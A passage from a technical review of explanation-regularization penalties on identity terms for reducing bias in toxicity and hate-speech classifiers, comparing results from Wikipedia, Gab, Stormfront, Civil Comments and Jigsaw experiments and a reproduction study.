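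Liu and Avci chose the penalty strength by F1 on ordinary validation data, trying powers of ten up to 100 million, and still ended up with a very strong penalty. Ross and colleagues' warning evidently doesn't apply in every case. Identity terms occur in a minority of comments, and toxic comments usually contain other clues, so a network may be able to ignore the terms almost completely without losing accuracy. On Gab, by contrast, raising α from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced false positives on news articles but also lowered F1 on Gab posts, so choosing by F1 would have selected the weaker penalty.

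Wang and colleagues included fairness in the choice. For each candidate, they computed

balanced score = 2 × accuracy × F / (accuracy + F), where F = 100 − unfairness

Unfairness, in percentage points, can be the false positive gap, individual unfairness or another of their measures. The invented results below show how the rules can conflict.

| α | Accuracy | False positive gap | Balanced score |
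|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.0% | 6.0 points | 85.8 |
| 1 | 78.2% | 2.0 points | 87.0 |
| 100 | 70.0% | 0.5 points | 82.2 |

Choosing the penalty by accuracy alone gives the weakest one, even though a stronger penalty would reduce the gap by two thirds while lowering accuracy by only 0.8 points. Choosing by the gap alone gives the strongest penalty and a poor classifier. Choosing by the balanced score gives the middle value, but this score doesn't weigh the two goals equally. At an accuracy of 78% and an unfairness of 3 points, one point of accuracy counts for about as much as one and a half points of unfairness.

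The choice of unfairness measure also matters, and Wang and colleagues selected a separate model for each measure. In one experiment with integrated gradients on comments about black and white people, the models selected using the false positive gap had an average accuracy of 78.55%, compared with 78.37% for individual unfairness and 77.98% for the gap in missed toxic comments. The classifier without a penalty reached 78.97%. These differences are small, but they show that no single α was best for every purpose.

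Wang and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.01 to 100 for most attribution methods, but for occlusion they had to search between 0.002 and 0.01 because the results were sensitive to the penalty strength. A range that works for one attribution method may therefore be useless for another. Dimanov and colleagues, who tuned by accuracy, found in 2020 that reducing the influence of sensitive features can harm both performance and fairness. Wang and colleagues got more favourable results, which they credit to their selection rule.

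A website that mainly wants fewer wrongly flagged posts could use a simpler rule. It could train classifiers with values of α a factor of ten apart, set their thresholds so that all have the same recall on ordinary posts, and compare their false positive rates on harmless posts that mention a group. Too strong a penalty would then show up as more false positives on posts that mention no group. The α that gives the fewest false positives won't necessarily give the smallest gap between groups. Since gaps are hard to estimate on small validation sets, it is safer to choose α by the average false positive rate and then measure the gap on a separate, larger set.

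## The first experiments and an attempt to reproduce them

Liu and Avci published the first test of the penalty on identity terms in 2019, and Kennedy and colleagues published another in 2020. Both teams reported that their classifiers made fewer errors on harmless mentions of groups and lost little or no ability to detect real abuse. Their networks are old and small by the standards of 2026, but later researchers have compared their methods with these results.

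### Wikipedia comments and template sentences

Liu and Avci trained their network on 95,692 Wikipedia comments, 9.7% of them toxic, and tested it on 31,866 others. They also evaluated it separately on the test comments that contained an identity term and on template sentences such as "Hug ___" and "You are a moronic ___". They compared the penalty with the two alternatives mentioned earlier, giving comments with identity terms ten times the weight and replacing every identity term with the same placeholder.

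The table shows averages over five training runs. The two columns for errors on real comments show errors as shares of all comments with an identity term, so the values are lower than the false positive and false negative rates.

| Training | Templates: FPED | Templates: FNED | Real comments: wrongly flagged | Real comments: missed | Real comments: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.77 | 3.51 | 1.1% | 5.7% | 69.2% |
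| Tenfold weight | 2.90 | 3.06 | 1.2% | 5.5% | 70.4% |
| One placeholder for all terms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.8% | 8.1% | 52.8% |
| Penalty from the start | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 69.7% |
| Penalty added to a finished network | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 66.0% |

The penalty almost eliminated differences between terms in false positives on the templates, and it removed about 27% of the false positives on real comments. The published F1 scores imply that roughly 13% of the real comments were toxic, so the false positive rate fell from about 1.3% to 0.9%. The share of toxic comments that the network missed hardly changed, so it hadn't simply become less likely to flag comments overall.

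It's hard to tell whether a drop of 0.3 percentage points is due to more than chance. Liu and Avci say only that no figure for these comments had a variance above 0.001, so the standard deviation could be as high as about 3 points. The false positives probably varied much less than that, but the paper doesn't give their spread.

The penalty also improved the ranking of real comments with identity terms, raising AUC from 0.910 to 0.949. The tenfold weight raised AUC almost as much, to 0.945, but made the network rely more on words like "homosexual". A better ranking on real comments is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped relying on identity terms.

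### Why the templates improved so much more

Because FPED is a sum over terms, a few terms with high false positive rates can produce a large value. Suppose the network wrongly flags half of the harmless templates for three of the 42 terms and none for the other 39. The FPED is then 2.79, almost exactly what Liu and Avci measured before adding the penalty, and correcting the errors on those three terms would bring it down to zero.

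Those words may appear in only a small share of real comments. The list also contains common words such as "old" and "male", and many of the listed terms had little effect on the original network. Comments with these words presumably make up much of the real test set, and the penalty has little to correct in them.

Sentence length also matters, because the identity term in "I am gay" is the only informative word and so determines the score, whereas a real comment can have a hundred words. The original network already classified nearly 99% of harmless real comments correctly. Many of its remaining errors probably came from rude or aggressive language, which a penalty on identity terms does not affect.

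The two tests also measure different things. FPED measures how much the false positive rate differs between terms, so it would be zero even if the network flagged every harmless template. Liu and Avci don't report the false positive rate on the templates or break down the errors on real comments by group. They therefore showed that the gap between terms nearly vanished on artificial sentences and that false positives fell a little on real comments, but they didn't show whether the gap between groups shrank on real comments.

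The placeholder's FPED of zero is an artifact of the test. Like deletion, the placeholder turns "I am gay" and "I am straight" into the same text, so even an untrained network with random weights would have an FPED of zero.

The placeholder worsened results only on real comments, where the network missed many more toxic ones. The network also made more false positives across the whole test set, 1.4% of comments compared with 1.0%, but fewer on comments with identity terms. The additional false positives must therefore be in comments without a listed term, perhaps because the network gave more weight to other words.

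A low FPED may also depend on the wording of the templates. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) lists alternatives for such templates, including "I identify as ___" and "I describe myself as ___" for "I am ___". Repeating the measurement with these versions would be an easy way to check whether a network trained with the penalty keeps its low FPED. It would not reveal a problem with the placeholder method, whose FPED is zero in any wording.

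### Gab, Stormfront and the New York Times

Kennedy and colleagues tested the penalty on BERT and on natural text. They used the Gab posts and a set of sentences from Stormfront, with 7,896 for training (1,059 hateful) and 1,998 for testing (246 hateful). The Stormfront data come from *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018), whose annotators labelled individual sentences rather than whole posts.

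Kennedy and colleagues can't publish their 12,500 New York Times texts because they don't own the rights, but the *Official code release for ACL 2020 paper Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers* includes one example, a short passage about criticism of the "austere, almost harsh brand of Islam" dominant in Saudi Arabia. It refers to Islam or Muslims four times and contains several negative words, so it is a much harder test than "I am a Muslim". For the Stormfront classifiers, the researchers used only the 5,000 texts selected with the ten terms on the Stormfront list.

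The table shows averages and standard deviations over ten training runs. The false positive rate on the news is 100% minus the accuracy, and "word removal" means deleting the listed terms.

| Classifier | Gab: F1 | Gab: news accuracy | Gab: news false positives | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: news accuracy | Stormfront: news false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 | 22.2% | 55.4 ± 2.9 | 92.3 ± 4.1 | 7.7% |
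| Word removal | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 | 10.2% | 54.6 ± 1.7 | 92.5 ± 3.4 | 7.5% |
| Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4 ± 4.3 | 10.6% | 53.8 ± 1.3 | 95.4 ± 2.3 | 4.6% |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 5.0 | 16.8% | 55.6 ± 1.1 | 93.9 ± 3.6 | 6.1% |
| SOC, α = 1.0 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 2.6 | 9.9% | 55.0 ± 1.1 | 95.4 ± 2.0 | 4.6% |

For the Gab classifier, the stronger SOC penalty cut false positives on the news by more than half. Word removal, a much simpler method, came within 0.3 percentage points of that result, but its F1 on Gab posts was 3.2 points lower. The weaker SOC penalty had the best F1 but removed only about a quarter of the false positives. Even the classifier with the fewest false positives labelled one news text in ten as hate speech.

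On Stormfront, removing words made almost no difference to BERT, while the stronger SOC penalty and the occlusion penalty each cut false positives by about 40%. This result is the better argument for using the penalty instead of removing words, but there were fewer false positives to begin with.

Many of the standard deviations overlap, but they describe how much single runs vary, and an average of ten runs is about three times more precise. On Gab, the stronger SOC penalty lowers false positives on the news by 12.3 points, with a 95% margin of about 3.6, so the drop is clearly more than chance. The F1 advantage over word removal has a margin of about 2.7 points, which leaves anything from half a point to six points plausible. On Stormfront, the improvement on the news is 3.1 points with a margin of 3.1, so it is borderline. The weaker SOC penalty's small F1 gain over plain BERT on Gab could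 easily be chance.

These margins cover only the randomness of training. All ten runs used the same 372 hateful Gab posts, and a different set would have given somewhat different results. The spread between runs also matters to anyone who trains just one classifier, since one run of plain BERT could easily flag 17% or 27% of the news texts.

The accuracy on news is a single figure for all the terms, so it can't show whether the gap between groups shrank. The gap may well have grown, since most of the penalties that *ER-Test* (2022) tried on Stormfront data increased the differences in false positives.

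### False positives on Gab itself

Kennedy and colleagues don't directly report how often the Gab classifiers wrongly flagged harmless posts, but this can be calculated from the published average precision and recall and the 1,214 harmless posts in the test set. The third column of the table below shows the results. The last column is an estimate of what F1 would be if hateful posts were as rare in the test set as in the training set.

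| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Harmless Gab posts wrongly flagged | F1 as published (23% hateful) | Estimated F1 (8% hateful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.9% | 66.8% | 8.8% | 67.9% | 51% |
| Word removal | 67.6% | 60.1% | 8.8% | 63.4% | 47% |
| Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 60.6% | 69.7% | 13.9% | 64.1% | 43% |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 70.2% | 69.0% | 9.0% | 69.5% | 51% |
| SOC, α = 1.0 | 64.3% | 69.4% | 11.8% | 66.7% | 46% |

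None of the penalties reduced false positives on Gab posts. The stronger SOC penalty raised them from 8.8% to 11.8%, and the occlusion penalty to 13.9%. Whether false positives fell in the experiment therefore depended on the text.

One possible explanation is that the penalty corrected errors on posts that mention a group and caused new ones on posts that contain insults but no group name. Kennedy and colleagues don't report the two kinds of post separately, so this remains a guess. Anyone repeating the experiment can check it by measuring errors separately on test posts with and without a listed term.

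The published F1 scores also make the stronger penalty look better than it would on a website where hate speech is rare. Kennedy and colleagues chose the Gab test posts to represent the different target groups, so 23% of them were hateful, compared with 8% of the training posts. On this test set, the stronger SOC penalty caught about 35 more hateful posts than word removal did and wrongly flagged about 36 more harmless ones, which is reasonable when nearly a quarter of posts are hateful. If only 1% were hateful, the same rates would mean catching 9 more hateful posts in every 10,000 posts and wrongly flagging almost 300 more harmless ones.

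The stronger penalty loses its F1 advantage over word removal when F1 is estimated at the training set's share of hate. A later experiment in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) fits this estimate. It used a network similar to BERT and a Gab test set with about 9% hate. An occlusion penalty lowered F1 from 49.6% to 43.4%, and blanking out the identity terms' embeddings lowered it to 43.8%.

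Part of the difference between the penalty and word removal may only reflect how readily each classifier labels text as hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues didn't compare the classifiers at equal recall, so we can't tell from their results.

The weaker SOC penalty kept both precision and recall at BERT's level and still cut the false positive rate on news text from 22.2% to 16.8%. The improvement is modest, but this penalty is the safest choice in the experiment for a site whose posts resemble Gab's.

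### Occlusion compared with word removal

In the previous section's toy model, an occlusion penalty had the same effect as deleting the identity terms, and the classifier then missed attacks on groups. The two methods also look similar at first in the Gab results, with nearly the same F1 (64.1% for the occlusion penalty and 63.4% for word removal) and false positive rate on the news (10.6% and 10.2%).

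But they reached the same F1 in different ways. Word removal lowered recall by almost 7 points and precision by 2. The occlusion penalty lowered precision by 9 points and, if anything, raised recall. So the classifier with the penalty didn't miss more attacks, as the toy model predicts, but flagged more harmless posts.

The toy model keeps the weight of a demeaning word fixed, whereas a real network can make up for relying less on identity terms by reacting more strongly to insults. Weighting hateful posts tenfold in training encourages this. Such a shift would explain the lower precision, but the word-removal classifier was trained with the same weighting and mostly lost recall instead. The penalized network must therefore have kept information that is lost when the words are deleted, or it ended up with a lower effective threshold.

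On Stormfront, precision stayed about the same and recall fell from 54.4% to 51.1%, as the toy model predicts. The drop is well within the variation between runs, though. The false positive rate on the news was 4.6%, compared with 7.5% for word removal, so the two remedies weren't equivalent here.

The results fit another prediction better. Occlusion also penalizes the combination of an identity term with its context, so it should have a stronger effect than SOC at the same α. On Gab, an α of 0.1 reduced news false positives to 10.6% with occlusion but only to 16.8% with SOC. Comparing occlusion at 0.1 with SOC at 1.0 is fairer, since their false positive rates on the news were similar. In that comparison, SOC's F1 was 2.5 points higher, as expected if it preserves more of the useful combinations, but the margin of error is about as large as the difference.

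### Moving to another platform

If the penalty teaches a classifier to use the context, the classifier might also detect hate speech better on a website it wasn't trained on. Kennedy and colleagues tested this by training on one dataset and measuring F1 on the other.

| Classifier | Trained on Gab, tested on Stormfront | Trained on Stormfront, tested on Gab |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.8 ± 1.2 | 53.8 ± 5.5 |
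| Word removal | 39.1 ± 1.3 | 55.3 ± 4.0 |
| Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 40.6 ± 1.6 | 56.9 ± 1.8 |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 41.9 ± 1.0 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| SOC, α = 1.0 | 39.2 ± 2.7 | 56.8 ± 3.9 |

When models were trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, the stronger SOC penalty lowered F1 by 3.6 points, within a tenth of a point of the drop from word removal. In the other direction, every remedy had a higher average F1 than plain BERT, but BERT's results varied so much from run to run that none of the gains is clearly real. Scores in the second column are higher than in the first partly because the Gab test set contains about twice the share of hate, which makes a high F1 easier to reach.

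The penalty thus made the classifiers less likely to flag news articles as hate speech, but not reliably better at detecting hate speech elsewhere. *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022) later reported a similar result on three other datasets, where two versions of the SOC penalty scored slightly lower on average than plain BERT.

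### The words that gained weight

Kennedy and colleagues also ranked words by average attribution before and after training with the penalty. The listed terms fell a long way on Gab. "Jews" fell 773 places from 6th, "Islam" fell 882 from 11th, and "Muslim" fell 1,855 from 20th. "Mexican" fell only from 18th to 69th, so it may still have been raising scores.

These drops are expected, since the researchers measured them with SOC, the same attribution that the penalty reduces. The drops of 260 places for "mosques" and 635 for "Muhammad" are more informative, because neither word is on the list. Like the fall of the antisemitic slur mentioned earlier, they suggest that the penalty has some effect on words outside the list.

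The words that replaced them are mostly hostile. "Infection" rose from about 2,570th to 12th, and "poisoned", "rotting", "traitor" and "destroys" also entered the top twenty. Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network learned from the context of the identity terms, since hate speech often describes people as a disease or a threat.

But "stayed" rose 5,606 places to 19th, and "alive" and "ought" are also in the top twenty. None of these words is obviously connected with hate. A word that occurs in only one or two of the 1,586 test posts can reach the top by chance, and the paper doesn't say how often each word occurs. The new ranking also fits the fall in precision, because a classifier that reacts strongly to "traitor" or "bastard" will flag many political insults that attack no protected group.

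Kennedy and colleagues are cautious about how much context the network captures. They give an example of a post that is too difficult for it, which defends Donald Trump's vulgar description of Haiti, El Salvador and Africa as true. Recognizing the prejudice requires background knowledge and connecting two sentences.

### The 2021 reproduction

In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiment for a challenge that asks researchers to check published machine learning papers. They mostly used the original code, and one of the original researchers answered their questions and supplied the datasets. The table compares the two sets of results.

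| Classifier | Gab F1: original | Gab F1: repeat | Gab, news false positives: original | Gab, news false positives: repeat | Stormfront, news false positives: original | Stormfront, news false positives: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9% | 60.1% | 22.2% | 29.5% | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| Word removal | 63.4% | 57.8% | 10.2% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1% | 56.5% | 10.6% | 9.8% | 4.6% | 7.4% |
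| SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.5% | 64.2% | 16.8% | 25.4% | 6.1% | not tested |
| SOC, α = 1.0 | 66.7% | not tested | 9.9% | not tested | 4.6% | 9.1% |

On Gab, the weaker SOC penalty raised news accuracy from 70.5% to 74.6%, a gain of 4.1 points compared with 5.4 in the original. On Stormfront, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.9% with the stronger SOC penalty. Both changes are small relative to the variation between runs. The reproduction did not test the stronger SOC penalty on Gab, which gave the original paper's largest reduction in false positives.

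The occlusion penalty held up best. It cut news false positives on Gab by two thirds, more than in the original experiment. Precision fell again, from 64.9% to 49.8%, while recall rose slightly. The loss of precision is therefore probably an effect of the penalty and not a chance result of the first experiment.

Purohit and colleagues reached conclusions that don't match their own figures. They write that they couldn't confirm SOC's gain in recall over word removal on Gab, because their precision, recall and F1 were lower than the published ones. But in their results SOC had a recall of 66.2% and word removal 56.0%, a gain of about 10 points, compared with 9 in the original.

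Conversely, they count the improvement on Stormfront as confirmed, although their news accuracy fell slightly. They also confirm average scores, including 54.7% for F1 and 93.9% for news accuracy, which they describe as the performance of the proposed method. These scores are averages of four rows of the original Stormfront results, and two of those rows, plain BERT and word removal, don't use the penalty. Matching them is therefore weak evidence about whether the penalty works.

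Several weaknesses limit the reproduction as evidence for or against the original results. Purohit and colleagues used an older graphics card, a Tesla K40m, on which one pass with SOC took about 25 minutes instead of 20. They say they had no time to run SOC several times, so its averages may rest on very few runs. At least one of their figures must also be wrong, because their average F1 for occlusion on Gab is 56.5%, but it can't be higher than 54.6% given their average precision and recall.

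They suspect that differences in the experimental setup caused the lower scores. Plain BERT also did much worse than in the original, by 8 points of F1 and 7 points of news accuracy, so at least part of the shortfall isn't due to the penalty. A slower GPU by itself shouldn't change accuracy, so a difference in software or settings seems more likely.

Purohit and colleagues also tried the method on tweets, with 6,555 for training and 1,634 for testing. Precision rose from 49.4% with plain BERT to 80.6% with SOC and 84.7% with occlusion, while recall rose by about 4 to 6 points. By the same calculation as for Gab, the false positive rate fell from about 7% to below 2%. It is hard to credit this improvement, which would be the most impressive of all, to the penalty on identity terms, and the paper doesn't explain it. Deleting the terms left precision at 50.7%, so they can't have caused many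 of the false positives, and a penalty on them should have had little to correct.

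## Whether differences between groups shrink

The first experiments on Gab and Stormfront counted false positives for all identity terms together, so they can't show whether differences between groups shrank. In 2025, Wang and colleagues computed separate error rates for each group. The false negative gap, the difference between groups in the share of toxic comments the classifier misses, fell for race, gender and religion. The false positive gap fell for religion but not consistently for race or gender, and in one experiment on race it more than tripled.

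### Civil Comments and Jigsaw

The experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT trained on more text. The two datasets were Civil Comments and Jigsaw. Google's Jigsaw unit released the second for a competition in 2019. Its comments come from the same archive as Civil Comments, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between datasets from unrelated websites. Each penalized classifier handled one comparison: black and white people, women and men, or Christians, Muslims and Jews.

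Wang and colleagues penalized attributions from several methods, including attention, occlusion and input times gradient, and averaged results over three training runs. The false negative gap fell substantially in all three comparisons, with both networks and on both datasets. For gender, accuracy also became more equal between groups. For race, predictions changed less when the group's name changed. For religion, the gaps in accuracy and false positives also shrank. Attention and the L2 version of input times gradient gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness.

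The gaps before any penalty help to explain this pattern. The table gives them in percentage points.

| Ordinary classifier | False positive gap: race | Gender | Religion | False negative gap: race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Civil Comments | 0.5 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 30.9 |
| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | 2.8 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 15.5 | 2.8 | 31.6 |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0.6 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 21.5 |
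| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 47.5 |

Each figure for religion is the sum of three groups' distances from their mean. With three groups, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is 75% to 100% of this sum. BERT's 5.8 on Civil Comments therefore means that the highest and lowest false positive rates among the religions were 4.3 to 5.8 points apart.

For race and gender, the false positive gap never exceeded 3.4 points, so a penalty could not reduce it much. For BERT on Civil Comments, the gap was practically zero and could hardly fall further. The false negative gaps were usually much larger, but some of the Jigsaw figures are based on very few comments. There were 200 test comments per religion, and if a tenth of them were toxic, each additional toxic comment missed would raise a group's false negative rate by five points.

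A classifier can wrongly flag comments about black people and white people at similar rates and still flag both too often because of their identity terms. Suppose it wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments about either group but only 5% of harmless comments that mention no group. The gap between the two groups is zero, but the classifier still has the fault that the penalty should correct. These test sets can't reveal that fault because every comment in them mentions one of the groups being compared.

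### Race and integrated gradients

The most detailed published figures come from BERT classifiers trained on Civil Comments with a penalty on integrated gradients. Wang and colleagues tried two versions, one that adds the absolute values of the numbers in a word's embedding (L1) and one that takes their L2 norm. All values are in percentage points.

| Measure | Ordinary BERT | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
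|---|---|---|---|
| False positive gap | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| False negative gap | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy gap | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

Both penalties cut the false negative gap by more than 60% but more than tripled the false positive gap. The penalized classifiers beat ordinary BERT on the researchers' own balanced score, which combines accuracy with fairness, only when fairness was measured by the false negative gap. They scored slightly lower than BERT when any of the other three fairness measures was used.

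In the table, the L1 penalty's accuracy gap equals its false positive gap, and the L2 penalty's accuracy gap equals its false negative gap. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely. The main pattern doesn't depend on the repeated values, since the L2 penalty's false positive gap of 3.67 and the L1 penalty's false negative gap of 2.14 each appear only once.

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. Suppose that 30% of the 2,000 test comments per group are toxic, and that BERT wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones and misses half of the toxic ones. Its accuracy would then be 78%, close to the published 79%. Two groups with the same true error rates would typically show a false positive gap of 0.9 points and a false negative gap of 2.3 points, just from the choice of test comments. The starting false positive gap and the final false negative gaps could therefore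 be mostly noise. The false positive gaps above 3 points and the starting false negative gap of 8.85 points are probably real, since they are about three standard errors from zero.

The published gaps have no sign, so a moderator can't tell from them which group is worse off. Ordinary BERT may have flagged harmless comments about black people slightly more often, and the penalized classifier may flag those about white people more often, in which case the penalty overcorrected. If the same group is worse off under both classifiers, the penalty deepened an existing disadvantage.

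The researchers chose α separately for each measure, so the table doesn't describe a single classifier. Nobody has published the false positive gap of the classifiers that did best on false negatives.

### Balancing the data and swapping names

Penalties compete with remedies that change the training data. Group balance gives each group the same number of training comments, and group-class balance also equalizes the proportions of toxic and harmless comments. Swapped-name augmentation adds copies of the comments with another group's name. Wang and colleagues tested all three on the same data, with these results for BERT on Civil Comments:

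| Training data | False positive gap: race | Gender | Religion | False negative gap: race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 30.9 |
| Group balance | 0.3 | 1.7 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 5.4 | 30.3 |
| Group-class balance | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 33.1 |
| Swapped names | 5.9 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 18.5 | 7.6 | 24.1 |

None of them reduced both gaps in every comparison. Group balance doubled the false positive gap for religion in one classifier tested on Civil Comments and increased it in the other three. Group-class balance, the method most similar to the remedy that Dixon and colleagues proposed, nearly halved BERT's false positive gap for religion but did not help with missed toxic comments. Of the remedies in this study, only the penalties consistently reduced the false negative gap for race.

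Swapping names made predictions for race much less dependent on the name, but both error gaps grew. This happened with more than one classifier. Wang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on either the comments about race alone or the comments for all three comparisons, which gave four classifiers. On Civil Comments, all four had false positive gaps for race between 5.9 and 6.4 points after the swapping and false negative gaps between 15.9 and 20.4, although the gaps had differed considerably between classifiers before it. On Jigsaw, the false positive gap for race also rose in all four.

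If the racial groups in the BERT example had similar shares of toxic comments, and one group had both more false positives and more misses, their accuracies would differ by at least 5.9 points. They differed by only 2.4 points, so the classifier must give one group's comments lower scores throughout, wrongly flagging fewer of them and missing more toxic ones. Since the name itself now has little effect, the difference presumably comes from the rest of the comment.

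This makes it harder to explain why the penalties reduced the false negative gap. Swapping weakened the name's influence more than the penalties did, so if the name had caused the original gap, swapping should also have reduced the gap more. Instead, swapping nearly doubled it. The penalties may have changed how the network uses other words, or they may have left just enough of the name's effect to offset differences in content. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

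Wang and colleagues also combined explanation penalties with name swapping. For race, average individual unfairness was 1.47 percentage points with an L1 penalty on input times gradient, 0.55 with swapped names, and 0.001 with both. The L2 penalty was less effective, with 2.76 points alone and 0.21 in combination. These reductions are large, but the researchers report neither accuracy nor error gaps for the combinations, and with swapping alone, individual unfairness fell while the false positive gap widened.

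### Why equal attributions leave unequal error rates

The penalty acts on the contribution of one word, but an error rate depends on the whole text. Even a classifier that ignores group names can have a large gap in error rates between groups if the groups' comments differ in other ways.

Suppose comments are either calm or heated, and 5% of calm comments and 50% of heated ones are toxic, whichever group they mention. The classifier has no access to the group's name and flags every heated comment.

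| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Calm comments | 600 | 800 |
| Heated comments | 400 | 200 |
| Share that is toxic | 23% | 14% |
| False positive rate | 200 / 770 = 26% | 100 / 860 = 12% |
| False negative rate | 30 / 230 = 13% | 40 / 140 = 29% |

The false positive gap is 14 points and the false negative gap is 16 points. Group A attracts more heated discussion, so more of the harmless comments about it resemble toxic ones. Swapping the group names would change no prediction, so a stronger penalty on the names can't narrow these gaps. Narrowing them requires either a classifier that can tell heated but harmless comments from toxic ones or a different threshold for group A.

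Removing the effect of a name can also expose a gap that was previously hidden. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, show this for classifiers whose last layer simply adds up contributions:

difference in average score = Σ (difference in the average contribution of each feature)

The penalty can widen the gap between groups if it removes a difference that was offsetting another. Suppose "black" adds 0.6 to the score of a harmless comment and "white" adds 0.4, while the other words add 0.5 on average in comments about black people and 0.7 in comments about white people. Both averages are 1.1. If the penalty reduces the contributions of "black" and "white" to zero, the averages become 0.5 and 0.7, and harmless comments about white people now score higher. Something like this may have happened in the experiment with integrated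 gradients, where the gap was small at first and then grew.

Özbulak and colleagues trained medical image classifiers with a direct penalty on the error gap between groups, and added a second penalty on differences between the groups' contributions. The best classifiers had error gaps 9.0 to 38.7% smaller than those trained with the direct penalty alone. The researchers chose these classifiers by their results on the test data, so the improvement looks larger than it would be in use. The second penalty compares groups with each other, while explanation regularization pushes each listed word's contribution towards zero.

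Wrong labels can produce a measured gap even if the classifier treats the groups equally. Suppose annotators labelled 1,000 comments about group A harmless, but 40 of them are really hateful. If the classifier correctly flags those 40 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, its measured false positive rate is 13.6%. For a group with no wrong labels, it would be 10%. This gap of 3.6 points is as large as the one that integrated gradients left for race.

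Penalizing a list of group names doesn't address differences caused by dialect. In their 2020 work on transferring the effects of bias mitigation, Jin and colleagues tried to reduce these differences by penalizing 50 words typical of African American English. They tested classifiers on 20,000 tweets in this dialect and counted every flagged tweet as a false positive, after finding that 93% of a sample was clearly harmless. With one training set, the false positive rate fell from 26.4% to 23.3%. With another, it rose from 21.2% to 23.4%, and blanking out the words' embeddings before training raised it to 37.6%. Dialect evidently affects a classifier's score through more than a few dozen words.

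### Gab and Stormfront

Two other studies measured differences in false positives after training with a penalty on identity terms, and they seem to contradict each other. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on Gab and Stormfront with an occlusion penalty on the 25 terms of the Gab list. They set each classifier's threshold at the equal error rate and averaged six runs. For each classifier, the table gives the sum of the differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, measured on posts from the classifier's own dataset and on template sentences.

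| Classifier | F1 | Difference on its own dataset | Difference on templates | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, ordinary | 49.6% | 46.4 | 20.0 | 27.9% |
| Gab, embeddings blanked out | 43.8% | 38.3 | 12.0 | 16.8% |
| Gab, occlusion penalty | 43.4% | 29.3 | 4.2 | 18.8% |
| Stormfront, ordinary | 53.7% | 18.1 | 11.5 | 26.9% |
| Stormfront, embeddings blanked out | 50.0% | 18.8 | 8.2 | 29.9% |
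| Stormfront, occlusion penalty | 51.5% | 13.4 | 3.8 | 16.3% |

With the penalty, the differences between groups on real posts fell by 37% on Gab and 26% on Stormfront. On templates, they fell by 79% and 67%. Blanking out the embeddings was much less effective. It didn't equalize the templates either, presumably because fine-tuning can rebuild an embedding that started blank. The scale of the differences is unclear, because a sum of 25 distances between rates can't exceed 25. Only the relative changes are therefore informative.

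These results use a different measure from the results for race on Civil Comments, which look worse. Jin and colleagues compare each term's false positive rate with the overall rate, which on Gab includes many posts that mention no group, and add up the differences. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 40% of harmless posts about each of two groups and 10% of all harmless posts. Each group's rate is 30 points from the overall rate, so the differences add up to 60 points. If a penalty halves both groups' rates to 20% and the overall rate stays the same, the sum falls to 20 points, even though the two groups had equal rates both before and after the penalty.

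The improvement on real posts may mean only that the classifier flags harmless mentions of all groups less often. In the templates, every sentence contains an identity term and each term appears in the same frames, so the overall rate is the average of the terms' rates. The drop there does show that the terms' rates moved closer together.

Jin and colleagues warn that the figures for real posts are less reliable because they come from far fewer examples. The Gab test set has 1,344 posts to cover 25 terms. Noise adds to the measured differences, and this noise shrinks as false positive rates fall towards zero, so part of the improvement may be a statistical artifact.

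In a smaller experiment with half of the Stormfront data, the penalty reduced the differences between terms from 20.8 to 16.0 on real posts and from 11.0 to 3.4 on templates. But it did not reduce the share of news articles wrongly flagged, which was 33.7% without the penalty and 34.8% with it. Measuring only the differences would have made the penalty look successful. Jin and colleagues suggest that the small dataset and the different length of its sentences prevented the classifier from generalizing to news.

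*ER-Test* reports mostly larger differences after training with a penalty. The study trained another network, BigBird, on Stormfront and tested it on Stormfront, Gab, and a set of tweets called HatEval. It used input times gradient and compared five formulas for the penalty. The differences are again measured by summing how far each term's false positive rate is from the overall rate.

| Penalty | Stormfront | HatEval | Gab |
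|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| Squared difference from the target | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| Absolute difference | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| Huber loss (a mixture of the two) | 1.90 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
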